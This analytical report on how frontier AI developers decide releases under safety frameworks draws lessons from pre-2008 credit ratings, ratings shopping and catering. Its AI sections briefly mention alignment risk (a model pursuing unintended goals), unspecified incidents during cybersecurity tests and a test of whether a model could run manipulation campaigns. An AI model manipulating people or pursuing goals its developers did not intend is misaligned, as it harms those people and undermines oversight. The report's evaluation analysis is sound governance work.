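The companies were better at describing their decision procedures, with ten of the twelve scoring at least 50% for their rules on how to decide whether to go ahead. OpenAI's framework makes its leadership responsible for final decisions, including accepting remaining risks, and lets the board of directors reverse them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide. Naming the people who must explain a decision improves accountability more than a score alone could, but those people are also free to decide what a vague threshold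 means.

Companies can also change a threshold before it restricts them. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, and its model Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded those for cyberattacks. The final framework, published in August, left them out. Google DeepMind once defined a threshold for AI research as substantial acceleration, "e.g. 2x", over the 2020–2024 rate of progress. A later version refers only to "historical rates". Both companies may have had good technical reasons, but neither gave a clear justification for the change, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company had learned something or wanted more freedom.

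The assessment has the usual weaknesses of a scoring exercise. A company gains points for having a threshold even if the threshold is too high to catch anything. The assessment gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while another rater, AI Lab Watch, gave them 5% and 20%, partly because AI Lab Watch also counted evidence other than the frameworks. SaferAI, which carried out the assessment, had helped write the framework of the technology company G42, which came third. SaferAI discloses this and publishes the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 individual scores, so readers can check for favouritism.

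### Releases that rested on judgement

A developer can use a threshold to decide whether to release a model only as long as tests can show whether the model has reached that threshold. By early 2026, some of Anthropic's tests could no longer show this. Its system cards, the long reports it publishes about new models, describe how it made decisions instead.

One of Anthropic's thresholds was the ability to do the whole job of a junior, remote Anthropic researcher. Anthropic used short benchmark tasks as an early warning, because it could rule out this ability without much argument as long as a model did badly on them. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic wrote that the model had roughly reached the limits set for these tasks. The company still concluded that the model was below the threshold, relying mainly on qualitative impressions of the model's work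 on long, complex tasks and on a survey of 16 employees. It reported that none of them believed the model could replace such a researcher.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, found this survey evidence weaker than it sounds when it reviewed Anthropic's later report on the same risk. Anthropic was using the answers to support a claim that the risk was very low, but according to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the lowest probability that employees could choose was "<50% chance" within three months. Someone who thought the chance was 40% and someone who thought it was 0.1% would have ticked the same box.

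Five of the 16 employees had initially chosen a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed the employees hard, but it noted that following up only with those who saw more risk could bias the result. The survey's title and introduction also told employees that their answers would help decide whether stricter safeguards were necessary.

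METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. Its own evaluations supported this, and after months of public use there were no credible reports of the model automating research in a dangerous field. The conclusion was therefore probably right, even though the survey could not establish it. However, the public use came after the release, so it could not have informed the decision. METR's review was also not fully independent, because Anthropic could veto its publication, though the company did not do so and removed nothing from the text.

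For biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic had better evidence. Opus 4.6 scored higher than its predecessor on a set of biology tests, which alone would have suggested greater danger. Anthropic also ran a trial in which experts attempted relevant work with the model's help. The model helped them slightly less than its predecessor had, and it still made critical errors that led to unworkable procedures. The company concluded that the model had not reached the next threshold, though it acknowledged substantial uncertainty about what a real attacker would need. Such a trial costs more than a benchmark, but it measures something much closer to the harm in question.

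Anthropic also made its process depend less on its own judgement. Its policy required a written case about the risk of sabotage by any model that crossed the research threshold. The company prepared a report on this risk for Opus 4.6 even though it believed that the model had not crossed the threshold. Anthropic (2026) explained in its log of policy changes that ruling out the threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like". If a company cannot tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, it is safer to meet the requirements that apply above it, at least where the company has the resources.

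Later that month, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its commitment to pausing on its own. The new version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), presents its thresholds as recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic now also publishes regular Risk Reports on its models. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the person who led the rewrite accepts that the move away from "hard commitments" will upset some readers. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research organisation, concludes that honesty about constraints is better than commitments that a company won't keep. It also warns that the Risk Reports still depend largely on what Anthropic says about itself, and that competitors may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

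Judgement can also make a company more cautious than its rules require. In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available because the model's capabilities had increased so much. According to a passage from the system card quoted in the discussion of *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier what do I think*, the decision did not stem from the scaling policy's requirements. One participant took this to mean the policy had failed as a gate. Another suggested that the model posed a specific threat the policy was not designed to catch. The two readings are compatible. The policy had no formal threshold for cyberattacks when Opus 4.6 came out, and that model had already scored about 100% on one of the main cybersecurity benchmarks. A company that relied only on its policy's gates would have had no reason to withhold Mythos Preview.

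Anthropic later turned the yes-or-no decision into a choice between levels of access. It released its next major model as Claude Fable 5, which had extra safeguards and was for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, which lacked some of those safeguards and was for a small number of trusted partners. Measured capabilities can help determine who gets access to what, even if nobody considers cancelling the release.

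Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, argues partly by comparison with an earlier model, Fable 5. The company had assessed Fable 5 as posing very low alignment risk, meaning risk from a model pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. Opus 5 was not more capable overall than Fable 5 and showed no new worrying signs. Comparing models this way saves work, and Hardy's interviewees trusted benchmarks for such comparisons. But if the developer misjudged the earlier model, it carries the mistake over to the new one. By September, Anthropic had raised its assessment of alignment risk from "very low" to "low" because of incidents during cybersecurity tests, not because of a benchmark.

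Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 also reports a test of whether a version of the model without the usual safeguards could run campaigns to manipulate people. The score fell within the range associated with one of the company's thresholds, but Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the model had come close to the maximum score and its targets were simulated people.

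Both objections are reasonable, but Anthropic raised them about a result that counted against the model, which leaves open whether it would also have dismissed a low score. A low score could be falsely reassuring, because simulated people might be harder to manipulate than real ones. A developer can avoid the suspicion that it dismisses only unfavorable results by deciding before the test which results it will accept as evidence and what it will do if the test turns out to be too easy.

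All of these examples come from Anthropic, so they do not show how other developers decide. The cards are also Anthropic's own account of its decisions. But Anthropic is unusually open in them about weak evidence, and a shorter, more confident report from another developer does not show that the developer had better grounds for its release.

### What is known about buyers

Developers can check a score themselves because they have the model, the logs and the staff to run tests. Buyers usually have less information, so a score could influence them more. The interviews by Hardy's and Li's teams do not measure whether a better trust score helps a vendor win contracts or leads buyers to safer systems.

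Hardy and colleagues trace benchmarks to computer hardware, where they helped customers choose from a growing range of machines. Public bodies valued standardised tests because they had to compare vendors fairly and thoroughly. Private companies cared more about profit and could prefer a cheaper, less rigorous comparison. For similar reasons, a public body might use an AI trust score today to show that it treated bidders equally, and a private company might use one to save money, whether or not the score predicts harm.

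Buyers might also ask for a score they do not find informative. Hardy and colleagues compared their interviews with a standard theory of why people adopt new technology. Benchmarks were easy to use, widely accepted and well supported by software. Their main weakness was usefulness, because product and policy staff doubted that they could learn enough from the results. Convenience and custom may be enough to keep a score in a purchasing form even if the people who fill in the form ignore the score.

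Relying on a vendor's figures can mislead buyers. Hardy and colleagues cite a study of five AI tools in an American hospital, none of which performed as well as their measured accuracy had led people to expect. That accuracy reflected how closely the tools' answers matched labels supplied by experts, which turned out to be a poor guide to whether the tools would help in practice. A trial on the hospital's own cases, judged by the people who would use the tool, would have been a better basis for a purchase.

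Researchers could measure how trust scores affect buyers by adapting the method Stevenson and Doleac used in Virginia. They would look for a jump in downloads or purchases between systems that narrowly missed a B and systems that narrowly earned one. RiskRubric had rated only about 150 models by September 2025, and few of them would be close enough to a grade boundary. PointGuard AI's grades for more than 36,000 MCP servers would provide a much larger sample, if researchers could find out how many companies use each server.

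## Credit ratings before the 2008 crisis

Investors have relied on credit ratings for about a century, so there is far more evidence on how grades affect purchases in finance than in AI. A credit rating grades how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. The best grade is AAA, followed by AA, A and BBB, and anything below BBB− is below investment grade, or "junk". Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch issue most ratings, usually under an "issuer-pays" arrangement, in which the party being rated pays the rater. In the years before 2008, these agencies gave AAA grades to trillions of dollars of securities built from American mortgages, then withdrew many of those grades within months.

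### How weak loans became AAA securities

To create a residential mortgage-backed security (RMBS), a bank pools thousands of home loans and sells claims on the borrowers' payments, divided into layers called tranches. The senior tranche is paid first, and losses fall on the lowest tranche first. If the tranches below the senior one make up 20% of the pool, the pool can lose 20% before senior investors lose anything. A rating agency decides how large this cushion must be for a tranche to be rated AAA.

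The answer depends on whether loans fail separately or together. The staff of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crisis, illustrated this with two bonds that each have a 0.5 probability of default. Suppose that each bond pays either $1 or nothing, and that a bank pools them and sells a senior claim on the first dollar and a junior claim on the second. The senior claim fails only if both bonds default:

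If the bonds are independent: 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

If they always default together: 0.5

The junior claim fails if either bond defaults, which has a probability of 0.75 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. The expected loss on the two claims together is $1 in both cases. Pooling therefore moves risk from the senior claim to the junior one without removing any, and it moves less when the bonds tend to default together.

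Correlation matters even more when the bonds are safer. If each defaults with probability p, and the correlation between the defaults is ρ, then:

P(both default) = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

With p = 0.05, the senior claim fails 0.25% of the time if the bonds are independent, 0.30% if their correlation is 0.01, and about 1.7% if it is 0.3. An analyst who assumed a correlation of 0.01 when it was actually 0.3 would understate the risk more than fivefold, even with a perfect estimate of each bond's default probability.

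Banks made this problem worse by repeating the process. A collateralised debt obligation (CDO) might pool the BBB tranches of 100 different mortgage securities and divide the payments into tranches again, with a new AAA layer at the top. A pool of several thousand mortgages averages out local misfortunes such as a factory closure, so the main remaining threat to its BBB tranche is a nationwide fall in house prices, which would hit all 100 pools at once. If each BBB tranche absorbs losses between 5% and 8% of its pool, and every pool loses 8%, all 100 tranches are worthless and the CDO's AAA investors receive nothing.

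*Ten Years of Evidence* (Griffin, 2020), a review of research on the crisis, reports that the rating agencies' CDO models assumed default correlations of only 0.01 to 0.02. Reasonable methods applied to pre-crisis data would have given higher figures. Some people inside the agencies saw the problem. A Moody's analyst wrote, "As the correlations increase our Aaa will be even harder to achieve."

The models' inputs were often false as well. The review cites an estimate that 48.8% of the loans behind RMBS without a government guarantee had an inflated appraisal, an undisclosed second loan, or a false claim that the owner would live in the house. The agencies used such details to calculate ratings. An AI assessor that relies on a vendor's documentation has a similar weakness, because it can apply its method correctly and still issue a wrong score.

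Griffin has a stake in some of these disputes. He owns firms that have advised the US Department of Justice on ratings and mortgage fraud, and one of them is a party to lawsuits against banks. He discloses this, and much of the work he reviews is by other researchers. However, his conclusion that fraud was central to the crisis is more contested than the individual findings.

### Ratings in rules and contracts

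An investor who distrusted a rating often had to act on it anyway, because regulators and contracts did. American banks, for instance, had to hold capital, meaning shareholders' money that can absorb losses, equal to 8% of their assets after weighting them for risk. Ordinary home loans had a weight of 50%, so $100 of them required $4 of capital. Under a rule from 2001, securities built from loans had weights that depended on their ratings:

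| Rating | Risk weight | Capital per $100 |
|---|---|---|
| AAA or AA | 20% | $1.60 |
| A | 50% | $4 |
| BBB | 100% | $8 |
| BB | 200% | $16 |

A bank that exchanged $100 million of mortgages for AAA securities backed by similar mortgages could cut its required capital from $4 million to $1.6 million, even though the borrowers were no more likely to repay.

Investment mandates had a comparable effect. Some pension funds could not hold junk-rated securities, so a downgrade could force them to sell a security whatever they thought of it. Sellers of CDOs also made ratings a condition of the sale. Griffin and Tang quote an offering document in a 2009 draft of *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* under which the top notes could be issued only with the highest grade from both S&P and Moody's.

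The banks that designed CDOs could adjust them until they met such a condition. They had free access to the agencies' software, so they often knew the likely result before they asked for a rating. If a tranche fell short, they could change its size. AI developers can do something similar when they run a public benchmark repeatedly before release. A pass then shows that the developer found a version that meets the test, which is weaker evidence than a pass on a test the developer had never seen.

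The insurer AIG had its own view of the risk, but its contracts still tied some of its obligations to credit ratings. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (FCIC) found that Citigroup, Merrill Lynch, UBS, AIG and others believed their own models and kept exposure to the supposedly safest CDO tranches. AIG had sold protection on such tranches through contracts that worked like insurance. Many of the contracts required AIG to hand over cash as security if the market value of a CDO fell, or if an agency downgraded the CDO or AIG itself.

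On 15 September 2008 all three agencies downgraded AIG. The company could not meet the resulting demands for cash, and the next day the Federal Reserve agreed to lend it up to $85 billion. AIG's own estimate of the eventual losses did not exempt it from the demands, because the contracts depended on ratings and market prices. Similarly, a company that doubts an AI trust score would still be bound by it if its insurance policy, or a customer's contract, required a minimum grade.

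### The downgrades

Senator Carl Levin chaired a Senate inquiry that used Moody's and S&P as case studies. *Opening Statement of Senator Carl Levin* (2010) reports on AAA securities backed by subprime mortgages, which are loans to borrowers with poor credit histories. The agencies had by then downgraded to junk 93% of those issued in 2006 and 91% of those issued in 2007. They had also downgraded to junk 97% of each year's AAA securities backed by loans that let borrowers choose a minimum payment and fall further into debt. Historically, AAA investments had an expected loss below 0.05%.

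Most of these downgrades came in bursts. In July 2007 Moody's and S&P each downgraded hundreds of subprime securities within days of each other, and investors stopped trading them. On 30 January 2008 S&P downgraded more than 8,000 securities. An early draft of *The Credit Rating Crisis* counts over 11,000 downgrades of AAA securities in this period.

The agencies had reasons to act sooner. S&P rebuilt its CDO model in the summer of 2005, then put it on hold for more than a year while staff looked for a way to justify not applying it to existing CDOs. Internal emails show that they expected the new model to require downgrades, which would disrupt the market and reduce confidence in S&P's ratings. In July 2006 S&P revised its mortgage model to require 40% more protection against losses for new BBB subprime securities, but it didn't retest existing ones. Moody's also strengthened its mortgage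 model and applied it only to new securities.

As a result, two securities with the same grade could have met very different standards, and investors could not see the difference from the grade. S&P later adopted a policy of retesting rated securities within a year of a model change. AI assessors that revise a method, as the Cloud Security Alliance has done with RiskRubric, must also decide whether to rescore old systems. Rescoring is costly and may embarrass the assessor.

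Levin also described deals that went ahead despite analysts' doubts. In early 2007 an S&P analyst complained that a UBS banker would not cooperate on a CDO called Vertical, and wrote that such deals were unlikely to perform. S&P and Moody's still gave AAA to its top four tranches that April, then downgraded the CDO six months later. In another case, an analyst asked whether loans from Fremont, a lender whose borrowers often fell behind, needed special treatment. A colleague answered that S&P did not treat them any differently. Five tranches backed by Fremont's loans received AAA in the spring of 2007, and all five were junk by 2010.

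Commercial pressure appears openly in some of the emails. One S&P analyst wrote that a new version of the ratings model could have come out months earlier if staff did not have to "massage the sub-prime and Alt-A numbers to preserve market share". (Alt-A loans fall between prime and subprime, often because the borrower provided few documents.)

An investigator chose these examples, and the agencies disputed what they showed. In October 2008 the president of S&P told Congress that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, had found no evidence that S&P had compromised its standards to please issuers. Griffin and Tang accept in their draft that the evidence at the time was mostly a few embarrassing emails out of more than two million the SEC had examined. Emails cannot show how often ratings departed from the agencies' own methods, or whether the departures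 mattered.

### Judgement added to the model

To measure the departures, Griffin and Tang (2012) collected data on 916 CDOs issued from 1997 to 2007. For each CDO, they compared the share that a leading agency's main model would have allowed to be AAA with the share that actually received AAA, and called the difference an adjustment.

The model was fairly conventional. In the 2009 draft, its results had a correlation of 0.82 with those of a simple simulation the researchers built, but only 0.49 with the actual AAA shares. About 84% of the adjustments were upward, and on average they added 12.1 percentage points to the AAA share. The published abstract omits that average but confirms that the agency frequently made upward adjustments and that the resulting AAA tranches grew over time.

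The agency made the largest adjustments to the CDOs that did worst in the model. In the lowest fifth, the model supported an average AAA share of 42.6%, and the agency added 26.8 points to reach 69.4%. The model therefore didn't support almost two-fifths of what investors bought as AAA in this group. The layers beneath the AAA tranche shrank from 57.4% of the CDO to 30.6%, which meant that much smaller losses could reach the AAA tranche. In the highest fifth, where the model already allowed about 85%, the average adjustment was close to zero.

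Analysts can have good reasons to depart from a model, such as an experienced manager running the CDO or an insurer guaranteeing some payments. Griffin and Tang tested explanations of this kind and found that these did not account for the adjustments. CDOs with large adjustments also suffered more severe downgrades than others, when they should have performed no worse if analysts had been adding useful knowledge. Some of that difference may reflect the weaker assets in those CDOs, but the model's results already took those assets into account, and the adjustments offset the less favourable results.

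The agency also departed from its own standards less visibly. Before April 2007, 91.2% of the AAA CDOs met only its default standard for AA. The draft estimates that this added 2.7 percentage points to the AAA share, far less than the adjustments did. After accounting for both the adjustments and the looser default standard, the average AAA tranche had the protection the agency required for BBB. The draft estimates the resulting difference in value at about $86 billion across the 916 CDOs.

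The bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city also made decisions worse, on average, by overriding an algorithm. The agency's overrides had the additional problem of mostly favouring its customers. A company that allows overrides of AI trust scores could watch for this by counting how many raise a score and how many lower it. If nearly all favour deployment, they are probably not just correcting random errors.

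Banning adjustments would still not have made the ratings sound, because the model's own results depended on very low correlations and on false information about the loans. Griffin and Tang show only that the analysts' judgement made a flawed model's results worse.

A comparison within one agency suggests that incentives were part of the explanation. In *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?* (2011), Griffin and Tang compared the department that issued ratings with the one that monitored them afterwards. The issuing department, which had different financial incentives, made more favourable assumptions about the CDOs. The CDOs it had treated most favourably were more likely to be downgraded later. The assumptions of the agency's own monitoring staff were therefore a useful warning.

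### Why two AAA ratings were no safer than one

Investors might have felt safer buying a CDO rated by two agencies instead of one. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013) tested whether a second rating justified that confidence. In ratings shopping, an issuer seeks several ratings and publishes only the most favourable, which creates bias even if every agency is honest. In catering, an agency relaxes its own standards to win or keep the issuer's business. If shopping were the only problem, a CDO with two AAA ratings should be safer than a CDO with one, because it met both agencies' standards.

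A study of 2,790 CDOs found that Moody's and S&P had both rated 84.7% of the AAA capital. In tranches that both agencies rated and at least one rated AAA, they agreed on AAA for 96.3% of the capital. In the sample with full price data, investors accepted a yield 0.04 percentage points lower when there was a second rating, which was worth about $1.5 million on an average deal. A typical rating fee for a deal of that size was $500,000, so issuers had good reason to buy both ratings.

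But the odds of an "event of default", such as a missed interest payment, were only 0.28 times as high for CDOs with one rating as for those on which both agencies agreed. The ratio was still 0.37 after the researchers adjusted for how risky investors had considered each deal. Only about 11% of the deals had a single rating from one of these two agencies, and those deals may have differed from the rest in ways the data do not capture. Even so, ratings shopping alone does not easily explain the result.

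Griffin and colleagues compared the assumptions behind Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same 716 CDOs. The agencies' estimates of default probability differed by an average of 30.3%, and their estimates of correlation by 57.2%. These gaps were large enough to change the size of the AAA tranche by 10.5%. The agencies still usually published the same grade, because each adjusted its result towards the other's. When Moody's model allowed 10% more AAA than S&P's, S&P raised its own result by about 7%. When S&P's assumptions about the assets were more generous by the same amount, Moody's raised its result by about 3.5%.

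The agencies did not discuss their ratings with each other, but the bank that arranged a deal could tell one agency what the other was likely to offer. Once the crisis began, their hidden disagreements reappeared. Whichever agency, S&P or Moody's, had originally judged a CDO's assets to be riskier downgraded it further. This supports catering over the more innocent explanation that each agency had learned from the other's view.

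*The Credit Rating Crisis* (2009), by Benmelech and Dlugosz, found some evidence of shopping. Tranches rated only by S&P were more likely to be downgraded than those rated only by Moody's or Fitch. Their data ended in January 2008, before many of the worst downgrades, and they noted that more than 80% of tranches had two or three ratings and so were less prone to shopping. Shopping and catering also overlap, since an agency has little reason to cater to an issuer that can't go elsewhere.

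A confidence index that counts raters, like the one RiskRubric plans, would have been higher for the CDOs that did worse. An assessor could guard against catering by publishing each engine's first result before anyone adjusts it or sees the other engines' results.

### Whether buyers noticed

Standards fell for ordinary mortgage securities as well as for CDOs. Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Vickery (2010), in *MBS Ratings and the Mortgage Credit Boom*, found that the ratings were informative, because deals backed by riskier loans received a smaller share of high grades. But from the start of 2005 to mid-2007, the agencies gave steadily more generous ratings to deals backed by equally risky loans. According to Griffin's review, a simple model using facts available at the time predicted defaults better than the ratings did.

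If buyers had seen this, they would have demanded higher yields on the weaker securities. Manuel Adelino tested for this pattern in *Do Investors Rely Only on Ratings?* (2009). Among mortgage securities with the same rating below AAA, those with higher yields at issue were more likely to be downgraded or to default later, so their buyers had evidently looked beyond the rating. For AAA securities, which made up most of the market, yields did not predict later performance. Griffin and colleagues similarly found that the agencies' upward adjustments for CDOs had no visible effect on yields.

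Buyers had a practical reason to look less closely at AAA securities, because the rating implied there was almost nothing to find, and pension funds and insurers lacked the banks' detailed loan reviews. Some buyers may also have suspected the risk and not cared, because capital rules treated every AAA security alike and the money at stake belonged to other people. Griffin and colleagues cite research showing that mortgage deals from large issuers, which received generous ratings, sold at higher yields, a sign that some buyers were partly aware of the risk.

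Adelino's result suggests that a top grade can lead investors to check less. Investors who bought lower tranches used ratings alongside their own research, while AAA buyers seem to have relied on the grade instead. If AI buyers behave similarly, errors in a trust score would be most serious among the A grades, where the fewest customers run their own tests.

### How much the AAA securities lost

A downgrade is the agency's revised opinion, and the money investors lost is a separate question. Ospina and Uhlig (2018), in *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008*, followed the payments on almost all American mortgage securities without government backing. They calculated losses up to December 2013 on those issued up to 2008:

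| Original rating | Amount issued ($ billion) | Share of principal lost |
|---|---|---|
| AAA | 4,402 | 2.2% |
| AA | 264 | 33.1% |
| A | 145 | 38.8% |
| BBB | 102 | 46.9% |
| Below BBB | 53 | 52.6% |

Ospina and Uhlig report in their abstract that AAA mortgage securities lost 2.3%. Subprime AAA securities, the ones most often blamed for the crisis, lost only 0.4%. About three-quarters of all AAA securities had little or no loss. They argue that these results challenge the usual account that bad ratings of mortgage securities were a major cause of the crisis.

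Tranching helps explain why AAA subprime securities did surprisingly well compared with AAA Alt-A securities. By the end of 2013, subprime and Alt-A securities as a whole had each lost 10% to 11% of their principal. But about 18% of subprime securities by value ranked below AAA and so absorbed losses first, compared with about 9% of Alt-A. On average, this cushion was large enough to cover the subprime losses but not the Alt-A losses, so AAA Alt-A securities lost 6.5%. The rating agencies had required a larger cushion for subprime loans, which were obviously risky, than for Alt-A loans, which looked safer than they were.

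Losses were only 0.4%, even though more than 90% of recent subprime AAA securities were downgraded to junk. The two figures cover slightly different periods, but even subprime AAA securities issued from 2006 to 2008 lost only about 0.7%. A Moody's table that Ospina and Uhlig use puts the expected ten-year loss on a security rated BBB−, the lowest rating above junk, at about 3.35%. The original AAA rating was therefore too high, while the later junk rating appears to have been too low for the group as a whole. This judgement benefits from hindsight, because nobody knew in 2008 and 2009 how far house prices would fall or how much support the government would provide.

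An average loss of 2.2% was still about 400 times the expected ten-year loss for AAA in the same table, 0.0055%. Ospina and Uhlig acknowledge this and say they call the result "ok" only in comparison with the popular account. The average also combines AAA securities issued before 2003, which lost almost nothing, with those issued from 2006 to 2008, which lost 4.8%. Part of this increase was bad luck, because loans made at the peak of the market were exposed to the whole fall in house prices. Even after allowing for house prices, Ospina and Uhlig conclude that the agencies had probably lowered their standards.

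Investors who had to sell during the crisis did much worse than those who could wait. Griffin reports that an index of AAA mortgage securities issued in 2007 fell by 75% and had recovered to only half its original value by the end of 2013. A pension fund that held its securities until the borrowers repaid might have lost little, but a fund forced to sell by a downgrade, or a company that had to hand over cash when prices fell, could not wait. Rules that used ratings could therefore turn a modest error in predicting repayment into a large loss.

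The study also excludes CDOs, where the agencies' errors were worst. Cordell, Huang and Williams estimated in 2012 that mortgage CDOs would eventually lose about $420 billion of the $641 billion issued, or roughly two-thirds. Ospina and Uhlig reply that CDOs only redistribute losses on the original securities. This is true for investors as a group, because some CDOs were bets in which one side gained what the other lost. But it mattered who lost, because Citigroup, Merrill Lynch, UBS and AIG had kept large amounts of this risk and had borrowed heavily from the rest of the financial system.

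The evidence supports a narrower criticism of credit ratings than the popular one. The agencies ranked ordinary mortgage securities in a broadly sensible order, and AAA securities lost far less than AA ones. But the agencies badly overstated how safe securities were in absolute terms, especially CDOs, whose performance depended most on correlation. The ratings could have helped a buyer compare two securities of the same kind, but they did not justify regulators treating AAA as nearly free of risk whatever the product.

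### What changed after the crisis

To reduce the official role of credit ratings in the United States, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required federal agencies to remove references to them from their rules. For securities built from loans, bank regulators replaced ratings with a formula that uses a tranche's position in the pool and the share of loans in arrears. Many other countries still let ratings affect how much capital a bank needs.

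The Act also created an SEC office that examines each registered agency every year. Agencies must publish figures on how their past ratings performed, and rules adopted in 2014 bar employees who sell ratings from helping to decide them. In Europe, a single regulator has supervised the agencies since 2011.

Before the Dodd-Frank Act, a bank could pay a small fee to end its contract with an agency and keep an unwelcome rating secret. The Act called for public disclosure of requests for ratings. Griffin and colleagues pointed out that this would largely solve ratings shopping, because investors could see which agencies an issuer had approached. It would do less to prevent catering, in which the published rating is itself too generous. They recommended that agencies also disclose their assumptions, their fees and every departure from the model. They also warned that European efforts to encourage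 competition could lower the quality of ratings.

Congress asked the SEC to study whether someone other than the issuer should choose the agency for complex securities, and the SEC reported in December 2012. Issuers still choose and pay the agencies, as they did before the crisis, and Moody's, S&P and Fitch still account for more than 90% of outstanding ratings. The agencies also still use judgement on top of their models. When Covid threatened many companies in 2020, they made qualitative adjustments to their ratings of securities built from corporate loans. Outsiders again needed to know how much of a rating came from the model, though the adjustments do not show that the ratings were wrong.

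Ratings remain especially important for American insurers. The states regulate insurance, so Dodd-Frank's instruction to federal agencies did not apply. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state regulators set common standards, converts a bond's credit rating into a category that determines how much capital an insurer must hold against the bond. After the crisis, the NAIC stopped relying on ratings for mortgage securities and hired outside firms to estimate the losses instead, but it kept using ratings for most other bonds.

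Insurers have since bought many more loans and bonds with private ratings, which an agency gives only to the issuer and selected investors. According to the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the number of these investments rose from fewer than 3,000 in 2019 to more than 8,000 in 2023. Smaller agencies issue many of the ratings. When NAIC staff assessed some of the same investments, the private ratings tended to be higher, often by several notches (one notch separates BBB from BBB−). The staff may have been too strict, and only later defaults can show who was right. But insurers benefit from higher ratings because these reduce the capital they must hold, as they did for banks before 2008.

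Since January 2026, the NAIC has had a procedure for challenging a rating that differs from its staff's assessment by three notches or more. The insurer can respond before any change takes effect. The regulator therefore no longer has to accept every grade an approved agency issues, a check that the 2001 bank rule lacked. Researchers still usually cannot see a private rating, let alone compare it with the agency's model, as Griffin and Tang did for CDOs using agency reports that contained both.

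## Who pays for an assessment and who chooses the assessor

A company that wants a trust score for its AI system can often choose the assessor, pay the fee and decide whether anyone sees the result. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluations of AI almost always take place under confidential contracts negotiated by the developer and the evaluator. Before 2008, banks similarly chose and paid the credit rating agencies that graded their mortgage securities too generously. Paying an assessor and choosing one create different problems, so a rule that solves one may not affect the other.

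### Catering and ratings shopping

Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, use a model to show when catering to a client pays off for a rating agency. The agency privately receives a signal about whether an investment is good or bad. It then proposes a rating, and the issuer pays only if it wants to publish that rating. This tempts the agency to call a bad investment good, but it loses reputation if an investment with a high rating defaults. In simplified form, inflating a rating pays if:

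fee > P(failure) × cost of the lost reputation

Suppose that an AI assessor earns $50,000 for a score the client publishes, and would lose $1 million in future business if a highly rated system failed in public. Inflating the score is profitable if the chance of such a failure is 4%, which makes the expected loss $40,000, but not if it is 6%, which makes it $60,000. In the model, agencies inflate ratings more for clients who bring large or repeated business, and in boom times, when more investors take ratings at face value and failures are less likely.

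*Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) models an issuer that can obtain two ratings in private and choose which to publish. Each rating is right on average, but the issuer tends to pick one with a favourable error, so the published rating is too high on average.

For AI, suppose that three assessors score the same system. Each is right on average, and their errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest score then overstates the truth by an average of:

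5 × 3 / (2√π) ≈ 4.2 points

The average of all three scores would not have this bias. The table shows how the overstatement grows with the number of assessments. The last column gives the chance that a system with a true score of 72 gets at least one score of 75 or more, the minimum Hugging Face suggests for a gate.

| Assessments | Average overstatement | Chance of reaching 75 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 27% |
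| 2 | 2.8 points | 47% |
| 3 | 4.2 points | 62% |
| 5 | 5.8 points | 80% |
| 10 | 7.7 points | 96% |

The overstatement is proportional to the standard deviation of the assessors' errors, and it shrinks if the assessors tend to make the same mistakes. With a correlation of 0.8 between their errors, the vendor would gain only about 1.9 points from choosing among three scores, but the score buyers see would still include the error the assessors share.

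Skreta and Veldkamp conclude that issuers benefit from shopping for ratings only when a product is hard to rate. When agencies largely agree, as they do about a simple bond, the issuer publishes every rating because investors pay more when they are less uncertain. Agencies disagree more about complex securities, which lets the issuer choose among differing ratings and perhaps gives it a reason to make its products more complex. AI vendors would also have many differing results to choose from, since Desai and colleagues found that safety benchmarks with the same label often produced unrelated model rankings.

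Buyers can protect themselves if they know which assessments a vendor has bought. *Opacity, Credit Rating Shopping and Bias* explains that investors who know which ratings an issuer has bought will assume the worst about any it hides, so the issuer publishes them all. When purchases are secret, investors can't tell whether a missing rating was bad or never existed, so the issuer can safely hide bad ones.

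Disclosure does less to stop catering. In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, agreed with the three main rating agencies that issuers would pay them in advance, whatever the rating. In the model by Bolton and colleagues, this removes the incentive to inflate ratings but does not stop shopping. Payment in advance may also give agencies less reason to work carefully.

Adding assessors may make matters worse. Skreta and Veldkamp find that when issuers pay, more agencies would increase the bias because issuers would have more ratings to choose from. *Credit Rating and Competition* (Camanho, Deb and Liu, 2010) finds that competing agencies inflate ratings more than a monopoly would. Economists have not settled the question, and some models predict that honest agencies win if competition is strong enough. An AI rating scheme can avoid ratings shopping by averaging every assessor's score,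 as long as vendors cannot choose the assessors.

### Evidence from bonds and privacy seals

S&P charged investors for its bond ratings until 1974, when it began to charge issuers, as Moody's already did. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), by John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after the change. S&P's ratings had been lower than Moody's, and after the change they rose until the two no longer differed. They rose only for bonds that promised higher fees or had lower credit quality, where the conflict of interest was greatest. That pattern would be hard to explain if S&P had only been correcting ratings that were too strict.

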